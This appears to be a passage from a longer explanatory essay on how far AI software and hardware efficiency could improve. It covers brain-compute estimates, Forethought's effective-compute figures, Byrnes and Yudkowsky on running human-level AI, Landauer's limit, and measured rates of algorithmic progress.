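In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate how much better AI software could get. Their research organisation, Forethought, published the note in February 2025. They measure progress in effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If new software needs a tenth of the computation to get the same result, effective compute rises tenfold.

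Their estimate covers training, and it has four steps:

1. A human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 FLOP at Carlsmith's central rate.
2. Training GPT-6 would take about 10^29 FLOP. This assumes that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which outside estimates put at about ten-thousandfold.
3. If the two results are about equally useful, the person learns with five orders of magnitude less computation.
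4. The brain is not the limit either, and better learning methods could save another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude.

The total is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13. A March 2025 revision lowered the upper estimate for the last step from 12 to 10 because some of the gains might overlap. That made the total 9 to 15 and the midpoint 12.

The second step was a guess about a future model, not a figure for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. The result depends heavily on this guess. If a system about as capable as a person took 10^26 FLOP to train, the person's advantage would be two orders of magnitude instead of five. Carlsmith's range for the brain's computing rate could also change the result by two orders of magnitude in either direction.

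Jacob Cannell would probably put the brain's advantage near zero. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, a forum post from April 2023, he estimates that a brain uses 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP in 30 years and predicts that AGI will take roughly as much training computation as GPT-4. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at around 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Cannell adds that memory traffic matters too. By his estimate, the brain also reads or writes 10^23 to 10^25 bytes of memory in those 30 years, while a graphics chip (GPU) performs hundreds of FLOP for every byte it moves.

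The evidence for the last step is even weaker. Davidson and colleagues argue that learning could become more efficient than it is in people, because people spend little of their time on focused study, learn little from much of what they see and hear, and have to share ideas through language. People also vary a lot in ability, which suggests that the typical brain is far from the best possible one.

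Another reason is that a lifetime may be much too short to train a brain of this size. According to a rule of thumb from a 2022 DeepMind study of a network called Chinchilla, training should use about 20 tokens per parameter. If each of the brain's 10^14 synapses counts as a parameter, the brain would need 2 × 10^15 tokens. At ten tokens per second, Cannell's estimate of the speed of thought, a person would take about six million years to absorb them. A smaller brain with more experience might therefore reach the same ability with less computation.

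In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes accepts that there is probably some truth in this, but he doubts that the rule applies even approximately to the brain, because the brain learns differently from transformers. He also points out that people's skills tend to level off with practice, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they need millions more years of experience.

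Davidson estimated many of these gains by asking people with relevant expertise to guess. When he discussed the figures on an online forum, a commenter added up the listed gains and got 4 to 14 orders of magnitude, not 4 to 12. Davidson agreed that the original sum was wrong and kept 10 as the upper figure for his main results. With 14, the total would be 9 to 19 orders of magnitude.

Davidson also tested the effect of a higher limit in a related forecast of how quickly AI could improve its own software. Using an upper figure of 16 instead of 10 hardly changed the chance of more than three years' worth of progress in under a year, but it raised the chance of more than 15 years' worth in under four months from about 0% to about 10%.

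Davidson and colleagues call their work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. The arithmetic gap would not change their estimate, which compares the computation used to train systems, not to run them once trained. At most, people's difficulty with multiplication is one more sign that the brain isn't the best possible design for every task, which they already assume in the last step.

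### Running a human-level system

Byrnes estimates how much computation it would take to run a human-level AI once people know how to build one and have had about three years to make the method more efficient. By "human-level" he means able to invent new science and technology as well as John von Neumann could.

He starts from Carlsmith's method of multiplying synapses, spikes and FLOP per spike, and lowers two of the ranges. He thinks the brain has closer to 10^14 synapses than 10^15, because the higher figure seems to come from treating all neurons like the large cells of the cortex. He also prefers 0.1 spikes per second to 1. Together with other uncertainties, this gives 10^13 to 10^14 spikes through synapses per second. At one FLOP for each, matching the brain takes 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s.

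Byrnes guesses that using the brain's methods directly would save a factor of a hundred, which would reduce this estimate to between 10^11 and 10^12 FLOP/s. He therefore calls 10^14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound. The RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card released in 2022, can do 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. He gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC from January 2023 would be enough to run such a system, and an 85% chance that a model on sale in 2033 could run it at 20% of human speed or faster.

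Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AI to need far more computing power. The median of 108 forecasts was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, 3,000 times Byrnes's bound, even though the question used an easier test of human-level ability. Byrnes suggests that the forecasters may have been imagining a much larger language model rather than a new and more efficient method.

Byrnes disagrees with people who expect AI to become vastly more efficient than the brain because evolution hardly selected for programming or science. He argues that when people propose better designs for intelligence, the brain usually turns out to use the same idea or a better one. Dropping functions that a scientist doesn't need, such as smell, might save a factor of two. He also disagrees with people who expect AI to remain much less efficient than the brain for a long time because evolution filled the brain with finely tuned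 machinery. He thinks a small team of programmers could reproduce whatever tuning matters by trial and error.

He is less sure about hardware. Some methods may suit neurons better than chips, or the other way round. For example, he thinks the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, mainly makes up for how slowly neurons send signals. A chip would have much less need for it.

Memory could be a tighter limit than computing speed. Byrnes originally estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of useful information. He reasoned that the sort of knowledge found in a language model takes up about a tenth of the cortex and might compress to 10^10 bits, so the entire cortex would hold 10^11 bits. The graphics card can read 1,000 gigabytes per second from its memory, enough to read 10 gigabytes about 100 times a second.

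In June 2024 Byrnes raised the upper figure to about 100 gigabytes. A reader had reminded him of Kim Peek, an American who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Their text might compress to about 3 gigabytes, but Peek also memorised phone books, which are harder to compress. Byrnes also admitted that he had confused the information a brain uses with the capacity it needs for learning. A learner may need room for many ideas that later prove wrong.

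Byrnes kept his overall probabilities, but the correction leaves less margin. The card has 24 gigabytes of memory, so a system that needed 100 would have to spread over several cards or fetch data from slower storage. Cannell has long argued that memory is the main obstacle. In *Brain Efficiency*, he estimates that one 2021 GPU has enough computing power for a brain-sized network but less than a thousandth of the memory it would need. About a thousand GPUs could hold the network, and they could run a thousand copies of it at once.

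These figures don't show that today's language models could run with much less computation. The general model in the example, with 10^11 active parameters, needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. At ten tokens per second, that is 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, a fiftieth of Byrnes's bound of 10^14 FLOP/s. If a more capable system needed as much computation as the bound allows, it would use more per second than this model does.

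The arithmetic gap has little effect on Byrnes's estimate. It is relevant only to the hundredfold saving, which he illustrates with the laptop that simulates a calculator. Without that saving, his range would be 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, still within his bound.

### A 1982 chip and a 1995 home computer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has suggested a much lower requirement. In a conversation that Byrnes quotes, he says a superintelligence could probably run a mind as capable and fast as a human's on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He also says he wouldn't be surprised if humans eventually got AGI to run on a home computer from 1995, though this might take a hundred or a thousand years.

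A fast home computer in 1995 performed roughly 10^8 instructions per second, a millionth of Byrnes's bound. The 286 was slower. Early versions ran at up to about 12 million clock cycles per second, and each instruction took at least two cycles.

One objection is that the 286 couldn't process vision in real time. By Moravec's figures, the retina handles about a million pixels ten times a second. Even one instruction per pixel would require more cycles per second than the chip can run, and finding edges takes over a hundred calculations per pixel. Yudkowsky had acknowledged that a system running on a 286 might have worse fine motor control. A system that worked only with text would not need to process vision.

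Byrnes thinks the memory limit is also serious. A 286 can address at most 16 megabytes, and he suspects this is too little to hold the knowledge needed for human-level work. Monroe and Chalmers's six-million-parameter chess network would fill three quarters of that memory if each weight took 16 bits. A program can sometimes recalculate facts instead of storing them, but the chip is probably too slow for this to help much. The memory objection is weaker for a 1995 computer, which also had a hard disk.

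Byrnes knows of no written justification for either claim. Yudkowsky has given general reasons elsewhere to expect a mind to need less computation than a brain uses. One is that processors work through successive steps far faster than neurons do. A fast serial machine can imitate many slow steps done in parallel, but the reverse isn't always possible.

Yudkowsky also uses arithmetic as an example. He argues that precise transistors can easily imitate noisy parts, but exact addition would take more noisy synapses than transistors. The arithmetic gap therefore supports part of his reasoning, but it can't show that thinking needs a million times less computation. His argument about serial speed and the objections about vision and memory don't depend on this gap.

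### Landauer's limit

Hardware can also improve by using less energy for each operation. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. For instance, an AND gate that outputs 0 could have received 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0. If the computer keeps no other record of the inputs, it has lost information and must release at least a certain amount of heat.

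Erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this minimum is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

Davidson and colleagues use this limit to estimate how much more efficient chips could become. A FLOP takes in two numbers and produces one, so with 8-bit numbers it loses about 8 bits. They round this up to 10 bits to allow for intermediate steps.

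| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Bits erased per joule at the limit | 3 × 10^20 |
| Bits erased per 8-bit FLOP | 10 |
| FLOP per joule at the limit | 3 × 10^19 |
| FLOP per joule today | 10^13 |
| Possible improvement | 3 × 10^6, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude |

The figure for today assumes efficient chips and low-precision numbers. Using the chip from the earlier examples, which performs 10^12 FLOP per joule, would add another order of magnitude.

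Ten erasures per FLOP may be too few for an ordinary circuit, which loses information at nearly every gate. An 8-bit multiplier has about 300 gates by the earlier method of counting. If each erases one bit, the possible improvement falls to a factor of about 10^5. Davidson and colleagues also cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that chips of the current type can improve only about 200-fold, so any further improvement would require a different technology.

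Reversible computing could in principle use less energy than Landauer's limit. A reversible machine keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so it doesn't have to erase bits as it calculates. Nobody has built a practical computer that works this way. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert reports that physicists who study how much energy computation requires mostly regard the idea as a non-starter.

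Cooling the computer doesn't avoid the limit either. Erasing a bit takes less energy at a lower temperature, but a refrigerator has to move the heat to the warmer surroundings. Even an ideal refrigerator would use enough energy to cancel the saving.

### Whether the brain is near the limit

At 10^15 FLOP/s and 20 watts, the brain performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. The limit of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule is 600,000 times higher. Yudkowsky gives nearly the same ratio, 500,000, and argues that the brain wastes energy by pumping thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of nerve fibre after a spike.

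Cannell replies that no practical computer could come close to the simple limit. In *Brain Efficiency*, he adds three further costs:

- **Reliability.** The minimum energy of about 0.02 electronvolts (an electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules) gives a switch that is wrong almost half the time. At 0.1 electronvolts it is wrong 1% of the time, and reliable computing takes about 1.
- **Wiring.** Moving a bit along an ordinary wire takes about as much energy per nanometre as one switch. At that rate, the brain's connections would need roughly 0.1 to 1 watt.
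- **Precision.** A synapse works with signals of varying strength rather than exact digits. To multiply with 8-bit accuracy, it needs about 100,000 charged particles, because the random variation among fewer would be too large. This adds another 0.1 to 1 watt for the whole brain.

Cannell estimates that the brain uses about 10 watts, so he concludes that it is within about a factor of 10 of the practical minimum for its size. He estimates that GPUs are within a factor of 10 to 100 of their own limits. If he is right, hardware can't improve by anywhere near a factor of a million without a new kind of computer.

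*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a forum post from April 2023, disputes all three energy requirements. Holding a bit reliably takes more energy, but a machine could in principle recover most of it when erasing the bit. A digital circuit could multiply two 8-bit numbers with as little as 0.32 electronvolts, while Cannell's estimate for a synapse is thousands of electronvolts. Moving information also has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. On Earth, superconducting wires could avoid much of the loss, although they need cooling.

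Cannell answered that he had meant computers that people know how to build, and agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". This resolves much of the disagreement. The critic is right about the laws of physics, and Cannell's figures describe an engineering limit that might or might not last. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* still describes the criticism as unconvincing, because it seemed to rely on the possibility of exotic reversible computers.

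Physicists consulted during Carlsmith's research also doubted that the brain is near Landauer's limit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel calls this very unlikely and mentions biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate roughly five bits. Wolpert presumes that evolution has highly optimised the brain's efficiency, because the brain needs so much energy. The two views are compatible, because evolution could have found a very good design for living cells that is still far from the best physics allows.

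Even if Cannell is right about energy, that wouldn't limit how capable AI can become. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* points out that a machine could be the size of a factory. A one-gigawatt power station produces as much power as 50 million brains use. Cannell replies that building so many chips takes time and money, which could slow AI progress but doesn't limit it permanently.

### Energy per operation and operations per task

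The energy a task uses is the number of operations multiplied by the energy per operation. Landauer's limit applies only to the energy per operation, so better software can still reduce the number of operations, however close the hardware is to its physical limits.

The example multiplication shows the difference. The last column uses 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule for the language model and one erased bit for each of the multiplier's 24,000 gates.

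| Method | Operations | Energy on current hardware | Energy at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 2,000 tokens of working | 4 × 10^14 | 400 joules | 1.3 × 10^-5 joules |
| Language model with a calculator | 10^13 | 10 joules | 3 × 10^-7 joules |
| Multiplier circuit | 1 | 5 × 10^-12 joules | 7 × 10^-17 joules |

Even on perfect hardware, the language model would use over two million times as much energy to write out its working as a multiplier uses today. This arithmetic gap comes almost entirely from the number of operations, so it doesn't affect the 6.5 orders of magnitude for chips or Cannell's estimate of the brain's energy efficiency.

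Much of the debate about rapid AI progress mixes up these two numbers. Cannell uses the energy limits to argue against the idea that an AI could quickly become many orders of magnitude more efficient by rewriting its own code. One commenter objected that rewriting code has nothing to do with the energy efficiency of the chip it runs on. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* also doubted that hardware limits would determine how fast AI improves, and thought the first step would be finding algorithms with abilities similar to the brain's.

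Cannell also makes what he calls a "softer and less quantitative" argument about software. He says his view of the brain as a general learning system correctly predicted that neural networks would improve greatly with more computation. From this he infers that there is only a little room for better software. A correct prediction about scale supports his general view somewhat, but we can't infer from it how many operations a better learning method could save.

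### Measured progress in software

Researchers can also measure how much software has already improved by tracking how much computation it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. In an early example from 2020, OpenAI looked at the computation needed to train an image-recognition network to the accuracy of AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 ImageNet competition. It found that this fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or by a factor of about 1.7 per year.

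Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for language models to reach a given accuracy in predicting text had halved about every eight months since 2012. This is a 2.8-fold reduction per year, with a range of about 1.8 to 5.3. In late 2025, Ho and another group of colleagues combined the results of many AI tests on a single scale and found a higher rate that was broadly consistent with the earlier work.

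MIRI's Technical Governance Team argued in December 2025 that the training computation needed to reach a given test score might be falling by as much as 60-fold per year. It based this on how much computation recent models needed to match the scores of earlier ones.

Two studies from November 2025 by Hans Gundlach and colleagues help explain why the rates differ so much. One found that the price of running a model to reach a given test score had fallen five- to tenfold per year, partly because of cheaper hardware and competition between companies. After adjusting for both, the researchers attributed about a threefold yearly reduction to better algorithms.

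In the other study, researchers looked for the sources of the roughly 22,000-fold improvement in training efficiency that the 2024 work implied for 2012 to 2023. In small networks, the innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold improvement, and others from published research for less than another tenfold. Most of the rest came from replacing the LSTM, an older design that processes text one step at a time, with the transformer. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation, so it is small in small networks and very large in the biggest ones. Including this effect, the researchers could explain an improvement of about 6,900-fold.

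There is therefore no single rate of software progress. A hundredfold saving over 11 years, the largest found without counting the effect of scale, is only about 1.5-fold per year. The measured rate also depends on the test. Predicting text tests general knowledge of language, while scores in mathematics or programming can rise quickly when a company trains a model specifically for those problems.

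The 60-fold rate may also be a poor guide to how quickly the most capable models improve, because it describes matching an old ability rather than reaching a new one. Once a large model can do something, developers can train a smaller one on its answers, as the Stockfish team did with a Leela network, or use the large model to choose better training data. When they build the first model to reach a new level of ability, they have no model at that level to use in these ways.

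In other ways, old abilities leave less room for savings. GPT-2 took roughly 10^21 FLOP to train. A saving of 12 orders of magnitude would leave 10^9 FLOP, less than the 3 × 10^9 FLOP that GPT-2 uses to process a single token. A system that takes 10^29 FLOP to train has more room to improve before it reaches such a floor. Researchers had not confidently measured savings much larger than a hundredfold at a fixed level of ability, and Davidson at first counted this against his high estimates. He later agreed that it was weaker evidence than he had thought, because old abilities leave less room for savings.

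To measure progress on new abilities directly, researchers could train a model today with as much computation as GPT-3 used, then estimate how much computation the methods of 2020 would have needed to produce an equally good model. They would have to extrapolate that estimate, because nobody trained such a model at the time.

Software would take about 25 years to improve by Forethought's midpoint of 12 orders of magnitude at the measured rate of threefold per year, and about seven years at the measured rate of 60-fold. Neither figure is a forecast, since progress could slow as researchers use up the easier improvements or speed up if AI does more of the research.

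The difference in how much computing a calculator and a neural network need for arithmetic would not change these rates, because the studies compare language models or image networks with earlier ones. But a model could score higher on a mathematics test if it had a calculator, so a study of training efficiency has to give every model the same tools.
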